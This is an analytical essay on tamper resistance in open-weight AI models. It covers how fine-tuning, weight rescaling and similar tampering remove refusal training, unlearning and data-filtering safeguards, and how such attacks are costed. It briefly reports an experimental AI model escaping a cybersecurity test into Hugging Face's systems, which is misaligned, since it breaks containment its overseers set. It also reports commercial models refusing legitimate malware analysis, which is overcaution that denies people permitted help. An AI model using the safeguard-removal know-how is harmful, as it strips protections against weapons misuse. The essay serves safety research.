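# Tamper resistance in open-weight AI models as a matter of attacker cost

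## Open weights, safeguards and tampering

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Developers often build safeguards into these models, such as training them to refuse requests for help with a weapon. But anyone who has the parameters can train the model further, which can undo the safeguards. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort needed to undo them. Many researchers hold that no built-in safeguard can be permanent and that the realistic aim is to make removal expensive, ideally a meaningful fraction of the cost of training a comparable model from scratch.

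Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They are also popular. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited by Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026).

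### Weights, training and compute

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The calculation uses billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. Whatever the model has learned in training is spread across these weights, from facts about viruses to the habit of refusing certain requests. Built-in safeguards are therefore stored in the weights too, and anyone with a copy of the weights can change any of them.

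Training sets a model's weights. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest phase, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the ones before it. A training algorithm measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Each such update, made from one batch of text, is a training step. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure after pretraining, on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Studies of tampering report the length of an attack in either steps or tokens. If each step covers 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 33,000 tokens in total, then 10,000 steps cover roughly 330 million.

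The usual unit of computing effort is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. A rule of thumb gives the total for a training run:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition to process a token, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to change the weight takes about 4 more, so training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token. This rule fits an example from the EU's official guidelines for AI developers, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion. "Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights count in the calculation.

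The same rule covers ordinary fine-tuning. For a given model the parameter count cancels out, so fine-tuning on a thousandth of the pretraining tokens takes about a thousandth of the pretraining compute. The rule counts only compute, not the work of collecting data or the cost of paying skilled people. It also covers only one run, and an attacker may need several.

### What publication changes

A closed model runs on computers its developer controls, and users reach it through a chat page or a programming interface. An open-weight model is released as a file that users can run on their own computers. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI. During the eleven days in between, Moonshot could monitor how people used the model,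 ban accounts or shut the model down, but it cannot do any of this to a copy on someone else's machine.

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up several safeguards, which Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Closed models rely heavily on filters, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A developer can ship a filter with open weights, but a user can delete it. The developer also cannot monitor use, check who the users are, or recall copies. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in this way, because it is an open-weight model, with more than 3 million downloads a month. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, concludes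 that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

The same freedom is also useful. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Hall reports that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model to help investigate because commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

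### Safeguards built into the weights

Without filters and monitoring, the only safeguards that reliably come with the file are those in the weights. There are three main kinds.

Refusal training is the most familiar safeguard. After pretraining, the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards refusals over compliance. Many models, including Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, are trained this way. The training leaves the model's knowledge in place and changes only when the model gives it out, which can depend heavily on how a request is worded. In a pilot study in *Guardrails Under Test*, which put harmful requests to 27 models, changing only the stated reason from causing harm to doing research raised the share of answers that complied from 17 to 42 percent.

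Unlearning is further training that suppresses knowledge the model already has. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built a method called CUT, which works on activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on its way from input to output. CUT trains the model to make a sum of two errors as small as possible:

total error = forget error + α × retain error

The forget error is the squared distance between the model's activations on hazardous text and a target. The target is the original model's activations, shifted in the direction that separates the prompt "You are a novice at" some hazardous topic from "You are an expert at" it. The retain error is the squared distance between the new and original models' activations on ordinary text, and α sets the balance between the two errors. On Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, CUT reduced accuracy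 on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, where random guessing would score 25. The score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0, but the damage was much greater in neighbouring subjects, where the model also lost its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

Pretraining filtering, the earliest safeguard, removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per model by the rule above. Their strict filter removed every document with two or more terms from a list of biothreat-related keywords, which amounted to 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. A gentler variant, used in the last phase of training, passed the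 flagged documents to a small classifier that restored the harmless ones. The classifier added less than 1 percent to the training compute. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but they could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

Unlearning and filtering target a model's knowledge, while refusal training targets its behaviour. Training a model to keep its goals limited would also target behaviour. Such a model would finish the assigned task, seek no extra access or resources, and stop when instructed. The difference affects the attacker's cost, because restoring missing knowledge requires finding it and training the model on it, whereas removing a limit on behaviour may not require supplying anything the model lacks. The planning skill that makes a model useful on a bounded task also works on an unbounded one, so further training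 only has to change how the model applies that skill.

Filtering training data also looks less promising for behaviour. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering out a whole field of science can create a durable safeguard, but filtering for simpler propensities, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not. It is also hard to say which documents developers would need to remove to give a model modest goals. Good results in biology are therefore weak evidence that a limit on goals would survive tampering.

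Unlearning falls somewhere between the two. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answers from a model's activations after unlearning with CUT. The classifiers did barely better than chance, which suggested that the knowledge had been removed. But later attacks on unlearning methods recovered knowledge with short fine-tuning runs, which indicates that much of it had probably stayed in the weights.

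### Tampering

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations so that a safeguard stops working. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing models against such changes, uses much the same definition. The main types are fine-tuning, direct editing of weights, editing of activations while the model runs, pruning (deleting weights) and merging (combining the weights of several models). Casper and colleagues also list quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) and distillation (training a second model on the outputs of the first). Jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a safeguard, don't count as tampering because they leave the model unchanged.

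Most research on tamper resistance is about fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have hardly tested several other types of tampering against safeguards designed to resist it. The published cost of removing a safeguard is therefore usually the cost of removing it by fine-tuning, and an untried method may cost less.

Tampering can also be unintentional. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents can weaken the model's refusals, which Hossain and colleagues call accidental tampering.

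### What the tests measure

Researchers can't responsibly test a safeguard by having the model help build a weapon, so they use proxy tests. For biology, the usual one is WMDP-Bio, part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark by Li and colleagues. Specialists wrote its four-option multiple-choice questions on six topics, including dual-use virology, past bioweapons and the engineering of viral vectors. The questions cover knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or forms part of hazardous knowledge, and the team removed whatever experts flagged as sensitive.

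The team kept 122 biosecurity questions that it had judged too sensitive to publish and tested two models on them before and after unlearning. Scores on these private questions were close to scores on the public ones. The public test is therefore a fairly good measure of knowledge of more dangerous facts, at least for those two models and that one unlearning method.

A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge it would need for a dangerous capability. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. O'Brien and colleagues add that real capability may require reasoning about images and using tools, which WMDP-Bio doesn't test.

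The multiple-choice format also makes some answers guessable. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46 percent. A model could therefore appear to regain hazardous knowledge after an attack when it has only become better at answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers made two stricter versions of the test. One keeps 868 questions, after dropping those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and scores each possible answer separately, so the model is never given the options together.

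Another weakness is that the safeguard, the attack and the test can all come from the same source. Li and colleagues assembled a collection of the biology papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions. O'Brien and colleagues drew their filter's keywords from that collection and later used it to attack the filtered models. This makes the experiment clean, but it provides little evidence about hazardous biology that the collection misses.

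To test whether a model refuses harmful requests, Hossain and colleagues use StrongREJECT, which grades each answer from 0 to 1 by how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. A model can score high even when an attack has badly damaged its general abilities, so they count an attack as successful only if the model largely keeps those abilities.

A removal cost measured with WMDP-Bio is the cost of restoring a test score. Getting real help with a weapon could cost more, since that takes more than facts, or less, if the attacker needs only one narrow piece of knowledge rather than everything the test covers.

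### The question of cost

Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so practical techniques "can only hope to make harmful forms of fine-tuning sufficiently onerous". What counts as sufficient depends on the attacker. If removing a safeguard costs $50, the price stops almost nobody. If a model cost $300 million to train and removing its safeguards cost a tenth of that, the price would rule out individuals and most criminal groups, but not a determined state, which might be able to train its own model anyway.

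## Does holding the weights mean every safeguard can be undone?

Someone who holds the weights and has enough data and computing power can undo every safeguard. A blunt version of this view is the slogan "Open Model Weights are Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This", which a commenter in the forum discussion *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad* describes as a convenient shorthand. CAISI (2026), the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, was more careful. It reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, appeared to resist jailbreak prompts better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. But it added that, however well such models resist prompts, "safeguards for open-weight models can be circumvented when self-hosted", meaning when users run the model on their own machines. This fits the view of Casper and colleagues that defenders can only hope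 to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

The argument behind these statements has five steps and concerns a weight holder, meaning anyone who has a full copy of the parameters and can freely modify them.

1. A weight holder can change every parameter.
2. Some setting of the parameters gives the model the harmful capability or behaviour.
3. Training can reach such a setting.
4. So no safeguard in the weights is permanent.
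5. So the most a safeguard can do is make removal expensive.

The argument is strong through step 4, but it doesn't show that removing safeguards takes few resources. Step 5 is also less of a concession than it sounds, because much everyday security also depends on the resources an attack would require.

### Changing every parameter

The first premise is true by definition, but it understates what a weight holder can do. Besides changing the numbers, a weight holder can add layers to the network, delete them, or replace a block with a different one that does the same job. A developer who builds an obstacle into the network's structure has to expect attackers to try to remove it.

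The premise does not hold for some forms of release. One example is hardware locking, which ties a model to particular chips. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) distinguishes hard locks, which stop the model from running on unauthorised hardware, from soft locks, which only make it slower or less efficient. One possible soft lock is a number format that only two widely available hardware platforms support. A soft lock just raises the attacker's cost, so only a hard lock would be an exception.

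Another option is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. A developer could publish an encrypted model but be the only one able to encrypt inputs for it, so every user would have to go through the developer. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, while current language models have billions. A developer can also keep some of the model's layers on its own servers. But attackers can easily reconstruct small withheld portions, and researchers don't yet understand how the effort required grows with the share withheld.

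Casper and colleagues don't count any of these as open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users can't run the full model independently. They see these options as possible stages toward a full release, and expect hardware locking and encryption to be useful only in niche applications. If someone extracted the complete, decrypted weights from a locked chip, the argument would again apply in full.

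### Reaching a harmful setting

The second premise is close to certain for safeguards added after pretraining, because before refusal training or unlearning, the same parameters held values that gave the model the behaviour or knowledge the safeguard targets. The premise also holds for the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered pretraining data. Their unfiltered model has the same size and structure, so copying its parameter values into a filtered model would turn the filtered model into the unfiltered one.

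The premise is false if a model is too small to have the capability under any setting of its weights, but such a model doesn't need the safeguard. If no model of that size has ever shown the capability, the premise is a guess. An attacker can also know that a harmful setting exists without knowing how to find it.

The usual support for the third premise is retraining. A weight holder can always discard the published values, start from random ones and repeat all of pretraining with the harmful material included. They can also distil the published model into a fresh one. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) put the costs of the two at the same order of magnitude and accept that no defence can withstand an attacker who can afford either. They therefore consider only attackers with far smaller budgets.

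The possibility of retraining sets an upper limit on the cost of removing a model's safeguards, but not a lower one. If a model cost $300 million to train, someone with the same data and expertise can get rid of its safeguards for about $300 million at most. The actual cost could be $50 or $250 million. The upper limit also depends on the attacker, since an outsider who lacks the developer's data and methods might have to spend more than the developer did.

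So the important question is whether an attacker can reach a harmful setting of the weights with fewer resources by starting from the published ones. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) considers three ways a developer might choose weights from which training makes little or no progress towards such a setting.

One defense is to leave the model in a dead end, where any small change to the weights worsens the attacker's results, even though much better settings exist further away. Theory suggests that such points are rare in large networks, and finding one is computationally intractable. An attacker can also escape by adding random noise to the training steps. Another defense is to move the weights far from any harmful setting. But pretrained weights are already close to good settings for many tasks, and methods designed to increase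 the distance have proved ineffective.

The remaining option is to make the model's error respond so sharply to changes in the weights that training is stable only with very small steps and makes almost no progress. Rosati and colleagues built a method that does this and slows ordinary fine-tuning. But they also proved that an attacker who knows enough about a defence of this kind can restore the original speed, with overhead that is only linear in the model's size.

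Sakamoto and colleagues describe a more general difficulty. In some networks, a developer can divide one layer's weights by a large number and multiply the next layer's by the same number. This leaves the outputs unchanged but makes training harder. However, an attacker can find the imbalance by comparing the size of the weights in each layer, and then correct it. A subtler setting, found by training, might be harder to reverse. The researchers looked for one in a small two-layer network for recognising handwritten digits, using 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates. No run preserved the network's outputs while also moving the weights far from their original values or making the error much more sensitive to changes in them, even though rescaling by hand proves that such settings exist.

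The developer needs effective training to find weights that are hard to train further. The experiment is only suggestive, because the network was tiny and neither penalty directly measured how hard fine-tuning would be. Still, the third premise looks safe for practical purposes, because retraining always gives an attacker some way to undo a safeguard, and nobody has found a general way to block the shorter routes.

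### Possible, known and cheap

"Can be undone" might mean that removal is possible in principle, that someone knows a method, or that the method is cheap. Retraining is a known method that can, in principle, remove any safeguard, but it is hardly cheap. To show that a safeguard is cheap to remove, someone has to carry out an attack and count its cost, including failed attempts.

People with access to a model's weights have undone its refusal training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Lermen and others, who removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat with less than $200 of computing. A likely explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues quote from a 2023 paper by Jain and others, is that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" on top of what the model can already do, so a little more fine-tuning on a relevant task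 revives the hidden capability.

The explanation doesn't apply to a model that never learned the material, since it has no hidden capability to revive. It may still be cheap to teach the model that material, but showing this would take a separate experiment. The $200 result is evidence about one kind of safeguard on one model, and the fact that an attacker holds the weights isn't enough reason to generalize it to other safeguards or models.

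This also changes how step 4 should be read. If removing a safeguard cost at least as much as retraining the model, the safeguard would still not be permanent. But it would do all that anyone could ask of a safeguard in the weights, because an attacker would gain nothing from having the published model for the blocked use. A safeguard that isn't permanent can therefore succeed completely or fail completely, depending on how much it costs to remove.

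### Cost as a kind of guarantee

Step 5 is compatible with offering guarantees. In *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety*, Rosati (2024) separated "strong" methods, which would prevent harmful training in principle, from "weak" ones, which would make it much more expensive. Rosati also asked how one might quantify that expense and provide guarantees about it. A weak method could therefore still come with a guarantee about the attacker's cost.

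Modern encryption is also weak in this sense. A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and an attacker who tries them all will find the right one. At a billion billion keys per second, trying them all would take about 11 trillion years. Cryptographers therefore state their claims in terms of an attacker with limited computing power. A typical example is *Training Witnesses* (2026), a paper on verifying how someone trained a model. It relies on hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fingerprint, and assumes that an attacker with feasible computing power has a negligible chance of finding two inputs with the same fingerprint. The paper also dismisses one way of cheating as impractical because it would take 100 full training runs on average.

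Safes are another example. In the United States, a TL-30 rating means that testers with a specified set of tools failed to get into the safe within 30 minutes of working time. The safe can eventually be opened, but the rating is useful because it specifies the time, the tools and what counts as getting in.

A proof that removing a safeguard takes at least a certain amount of work would also be a guarantee. In one respect it would be better than what ordinary ciphers offer, since nobody has proved that they can't be broken quickly. Such a proof, called a certificate, must cover every attack in a stated family. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing harmful information from a model is not enough to provide one.

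The comparison with ciphers supports the idea of security through cost, but it doesn't show that model safeguards have achieved it. Ciphers have several advantages that these safeguards lack.

It is harder to tell whether an attacker has removed a safeguard than whether they have broken a cipher, which means recovering the key or the message. Removing a safeguard means reaching some level of harmful performance, which researchers have to define and then measure with proxies such as multiple-choice questions, so two competent teams can disagree about whether an attack succeeded.

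Ciphers have also survived long public attack. AES, the most widely used, became a US standard in 2001 after an open competition in which rival teams tried to break one another's designs. In its first two decades, the best published attacks reduced the work of finding a 128-bit key by a factor of only about four. A much smaller field has studied model safeguards for a few years, and has hardly studied some types of tampering. Sakamoto and colleagues do borrow one rule from cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle, under which a defence must hold even if the attacker knows exactly how it works. This is a realistic assumption for open weights, because the attacker has the model and can study it for as long as they like.

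Locking a model differs most from encryption in the gap between how much work security creates for the user and how much it creates for the attacker. Adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the work of trying every key, while the user barely notices. Sakamoto and colleagues count a model as locked if the lock multiplies the cost of adapting it by any factor above 1, and they accept that harmless fine-tuning becomes more expensive too. The gap is also limited, because an attacker can train another model if adapting the published weights is too much work.

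The reason is that a cipher's legitimate user has a key that the attacker lacks, whereas with open weights both download the same file and can do the same things with it. A developer may withhold some details of how it built the defence, but it has to release everything needed to run the model.

The safe is in some ways a closer comparison, since its rating is a modest figure from a practical test. But half an hour of resistance helps a safe's owner because an alarm can bring the police in that time, whereas nobody interrupts an attack on a downloaded model. A delay matters there only through what it costs the attacker, who can keep trying unnoticed for as long as the budget lasts. Opening one safe also leaves the others shut, but a weight holder who recovers an unlocked model can pass it on, as Sakamoto and colleagues point out.

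### Where the cost view came from

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) is an early statement of the aim. The weights of Meta's Llama model had leaked online despite restrictions on access, and the researchers concluded that developers should plan for attackers eventually getting hold of model parameters. They wanted a last line of defence in the model itself, so that harmful fine-tuning would take so much extra data or computing that "an adversary would rather start from scratch". They gave one formula for the extra data and another for the extra computing.

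One study tested whether a very small language model could be trained to resist fine-tuning for one task while staying useful for another. The model was meant to identify people's professions from short biographies, but not their gender. The training method repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model to identify gender, then adjusted the starting weights to make the attack less successful while maintaining performance on professions. The researchers then attacked the protected model themselves, running a search of 50 fine-tuning trials six times. It learned to identify gender about as poorly as a model with random weights, regardless of the amount of data. Simulating just 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to produce this result, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps.

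In this experiment, starting "from scratch" meant training a randomly initialised model on the same small set of biographies, with no pretraining, which took little compute. For help with a weapon, starting from scratch would mean repeating an enormous training run, and a safeguard would have to withstand correspondingly large attacks. Henderson and colleagues also recognised that an attacker could reset parts of a protected network, or even most of it, and retrain from there. This would get round the defence but discard some of the expensive pretraining, which was the loss they wanted to impose on attackers.

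Their paper did not specify how well-resourced an attacker the defender should plan for. The question came up in 2024 in the comments on Rosati's post on the forum LessWrong, where a reader pointed out that a recent defence had been tested against only one pass of fine-tuning over 10,000 examples. At 500 tokens per example, that would be 5 million tokens, or a millionth of the data for a model pretrained on 5 trillion tokens.

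The reader suggested assuming much larger attacker budgets. For the open-source community unlocking models trained to be harmless, defenders should assume at least $1 million and perhaps far more. For China or large terrorist groups, they should assume 1 to 10 percent of the cost of training the model from scratch, or $3 million to $30 million for a $300 million model. The reader had thought about defending against attackers that well funded and saw no promising way to do it.

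Rosati agreed that the attacks in the work so far were "baby" sized and that this kind of defence would not affect groups able to train from scratch, but thought it worth trying to stop everyone with less money. Rosati also described a future in which training a leading model costs billions of dollars and governments can detect anyone doing it. Attackers would then have a strong reason to start from published weights, and a safeguard that cost nearly as much to remove as retraining would be very valuable.

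This exchange redefined the problem more than it settled it. The reader doubts that anyone can build a barrier that would cost attackers millions of dollars to break, which is a question for experiments. Rosati's reply is about how useful such a barrier would be if it could be built, so both can be right.

### The danger of false confidence

The most serious objection to aiming only to make tampering harder is that people will overestimate the defences and take risks they would otherwise have avoided. Henderson and colleagues themselves warned of over-confidence and expected a back-and-forth in which attackers learn to overcome some of the defences.

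Later results support the warning to some extent. The first version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a method called TAR, whose safeguards were supposed to survive thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The abstract of the published version (2025) claimed only hundreds. Casper and colleagues find the same pattern across the field. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack them, even the best withstand only several hundred steps.

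Even an accurate step count can make an attack sound harder than it is. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say it isn't clear whether anyone can make a model resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier to misuse, or how much the need to obtain training data would hinder attackers.

The usual reply is that partial barriers are normal in security. People lock their bicycles knowing that a thief with the right tool can cut the lock. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, though highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. A modest barrier may therefore stop many casual attempts. Henderson and colleagues saw their method as one layer, to be combined with licences, access controls and other measures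 that each add to an attacker's costs.

The reply holds for locks but is less convincing for models. A user who lacks the skill to remove a safeguard can look for a copy without it, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The other layers of protection are also weaker, because many of the measures that protect a closed model stop working once the weights are public.

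False confidence in a safeguard does more harm when it affects the decision to publish. If a developer was going to release the weights anyway, even a safeguard that costs $200 to remove is a small improvement, provided it doesn't make the model worse for legitimate users. The danger is that a developer will publish a model because it believes removing the safeguard would cost $10 million, and be unable to take the model back after learning that the true figure is $200.

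## Measuring removal cost against the cost of retraining

Researchers use training steps, tokens, hours or dollars to measure how hard a safeguard is to remove, and the same attack can look large in one unit and tiny in another. To compare the cost of removing a safeguard with the cost of retraining, a developer has to decide which attacks count, when an attack has succeeded and which expenses to include.

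### Defining removal cost

Removal cost is the least an attacker can spend to bring a released model up to a set level of harmful performance, known as the recovery threshold:

removal cost = the smallest cost(a) among attacks a in 𝒜 that reach performance p

Here 𝒜 is the attack family, meaning the set of tampering methods the claim covers, and p is the recovery threshold. The definition uses the smallest cost because attackers can choose their method. If one method costs $50,000 and another costs $300, the removal cost is $300.

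The removal cost can only fall or stay the same when a method is added to the family, and can only rise or stay the same when the threshold is raised. A cost figure therefore means little without the family and threshold used to measure it. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on the cost. If someone removes a safeguard for $300, removal costs at most $300. Showing that it costs at least $300 would require ruling out every cheaper attack in the family.

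Rosati and colleagues use a similar definition in their paper on information removal. They count the training updates an attack needs before its average error falls to a chosen level, then take the smallest count across the family of attacks. The count is infinite if no attack reaches that level. It leaves out any work done before training starts, so a full cost estimate has to add that work.

The researchers attacked two models from O'Brien and colleagues, one with filtered pretraining data and one without. The unfiltered model took a median of 125 updates to reach 60 percent accuracy on the attacker's training questions, and the filtered one took 150. The researchers then rescaled some of the weights in a single pass, which needed no training and left each model's outputs unchanged. One rescaling raised the unfiltered model's count to 225 updates, and another lowered the filtered model's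 to 125. An attacker would choose the version that trains fastest, so counting updates from the released weights can overstate the attacker's cost.

Studies also use different thresholds for a completed attack. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of small models, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They counted an attack as complete when the filtered model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one. This threshold is demanding, and an attacker who wants only part of the lost ability would need less compute.

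### The advantage of starting from published weights

Henderson and colleagues proposed two measures of what an attacker gains from a released model. Both compare it with a model of the same design whose weights are random. The first measure is the data advantage:

data advantage = max M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max M(f(θʳ, Dₙ)), with each maximum taken over f in F

- θ stands for the released weights and θʳ for random ones.
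- Dₙ is a set of n training examples for the harmful task.
- f is one way of adapting a model, such as fine-tuning with particular settings.
- F is the set of adaptation methods the attacker can try. A larger F corresponds loosely to a larger budget.
- M is the adapted model's score on the harmful task, where higher is better.

The attacker gets the same examples and the same search budget for the released model and the random one, and keeps the best result from each. If the released model reaches 80 percent accuracy with 100 examples and the random one reaches 55 percent, the data advantage is 25 points. Averaging the advantage over different numbers of examples gives an overall figure.

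The second measure is the compute saving:

compute saving = C(F, θʳ, p) − C(F, θ, p)

C is the compute an attacker uses, trying methods from F, to find a model that performs at level p. It can be measured in FLOP, training steps, settings tried or hours. The data advantage is a useful measure when the attacker has few examples. With plenty of cheap data, even a random model may eventually learn the task, so the released weights mainly save compute. Henderson and colleagues' experiment measured only the data advantage.

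The ideal value for both measures is zero or less. At zero, the released weights are no more useful for the harmful task than random ones, and below zero they are a worse starting point. But a weight holder can always replace them with random numbers. If F includes this option, neither measure can fall below zero, so making the weights worse than random only helps against attackers who don't think of starting over.

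A value near zero doesn't prove that a safeguard works, because pretraining may never have helped with the task. In the original biographies that Henderson and colleagues used, a randomly initialized model learned to identify gender with over 90 percent accuracy from only 10 examples. Pretraining gave almost no advantage for a safeguard to remove, so the researchers made the task harder by replacing all pronouns with "they" and "their". A fair test therefore also needs the score of an unprotected pretrained model.

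### The cost ratio

The cost ratio puts the same comparison in the form of a fraction:

cost ratio = removal cost ÷ cost of retraining a comparable model from scratch

If both costs include only compute and use the same threshold, the compute saving equals the retraining cost multiplied by (1 − cost ratio), so the saving is zero when the ratio is 1. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes research into methods meant to move the ratio towards 1 by making removal take effort "more comparable to full retraining".

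An illustrative example shows how far away that is for a short attack. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose also that each GPU, the type of chip used for training, does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP per hour and rents for $2 an hour. Retraining then takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours and costs about $8.75 million. The rental price is an assumption. The speed is realistic, since one of O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 15,600 GPU-hours, which works out to 1.45 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP per GPU-hour.

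Suppose an attacker fine-tunes the model on 300 million tokens. This takes 1.26 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 87.5 GPU-hours, and costs about $175. If the attack succeeds, the removal cost is at most 0.002 percent of the retraining cost, counting only compute. For removal to cost 1 percent as much as retraining, the attacker would have to spend about $87,500, enough to fine-tune on 150 billion tokens.

When the attacker updates every weight, the number of parameters cancels out and the compute ratio equals the token ratio. Dividing 300 million tokens by 15 trillion gives the same 0.002 percent. The dollar ratio is also the same if the attacker pays the same hourly price for chips as the developer and uses them as efficiently. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need somewhat less compute per token.

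A low ratio can reflect a long pretraining run rather than a cheap attack. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 15 trillion tokens and a Qwen model of the same size trained on 36 trillion. Fine-tuning either one on 300 million tokens would cost $20 at the prices above, but the compute required would be 0.002 percent of the Llama model's pretraining compute and 0.0008 percent of the Qwen model's. The ratio is useful for comparing models, but whether an attacker can afford the attack depends on the dollar cost.

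A ratio measured on a small model does not carry over to a large one. Rathi and Radford tested models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the larger ones needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining compute, to recover the medical ability.

### Choosing the right comparison

The full original run is the simplest denominator, because anyone can estimate its compute from the published numbers of parameters and tokens. It still leaves some choices, such as whether to count a single run or the whole project. At $2 per GPU-hour, one of O'Brien and colleagues' runs would cost about $31,000, but the contract for all the project's pretraining runs, which produced several models, came to $476,000. Someone repeating a known recipe could skip most of the experiments, but an outsider might have to run their own.

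A bigger problem is that an attacker may not want everything the original training run provided. Pretraining covers poetry, tax law and football, none of which helps build a weapon. The attacker needs only the cheapest model that can help with the harmful task, which might be a smaller model with narrower training, a distilled model or another open-weight model.

Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion well-chosen tokens, would be good enough for the attacker. At the same prices it would cost about $58,000, or 0.7 percent of the cost of retraining the 70-billion-parameter model. A safeguard that cost $87,500 to remove would already be the more expensive option. Raising its removal cost to $1 million wouldn't help, because the attacker would train the smaller model instead. So the protection a safeguard can give is limited:

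effective barrier = the smaller of removal cost and the cost of the cheapest alternative

A safeguard barely hinders attackers if another open-weight model offers the same help without one. Henderson and colleagues made this point about access restrictions, which attackers can avoid by switching to an equally capable open model. Tse and colleagues also argue that a release adds little risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. They add that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such alternatives.

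The cost of the narrow alternatives is uncertain. A model may need general reasoning to help with a long and difficult project, and it might acquire that only through broad training. Distillation has limits too, since a model that lacks hazardous knowledge can't pass it on, and the attacker would need another source.

Even if no cheap alternative exists, removal may cost far less than retraining, because an attacker can keep the model's language and reasoning skills and add only what is missing. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, leaving out the biology articles for one model. Those articles made up 3.7 percent of the dataset, or about 137 million tokens. They then fine-tuned this model on a mixture of half biology and half other text. It needed 85 million biology tokens to match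 the biology performance of the model trained on the full dataset.

The biology text in this attack amounted to 2.3 percent of the original run's tokens, and the full mixture, half of which was biology text, amounted to 4.6 percent. The filter looks weak by that measure. But the attack's biology text also amounted to 62 percent of the biology text the filter had removed, so the filter did well relative to what it withheld, because the attacker had to repeat most of the missing training.

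This suggests a rough limit on how much protection filtering can provide. If an attacker can restore the missing knowledge by training once on the removed text, the ratio of attack compute to retraining compute can't be much higher than that text's share of the original data. In the 70-billion-parameter example, if the hazardous material were 0.1 percent of the 15 trillion tokens, training on all of it would cost about $8,750.

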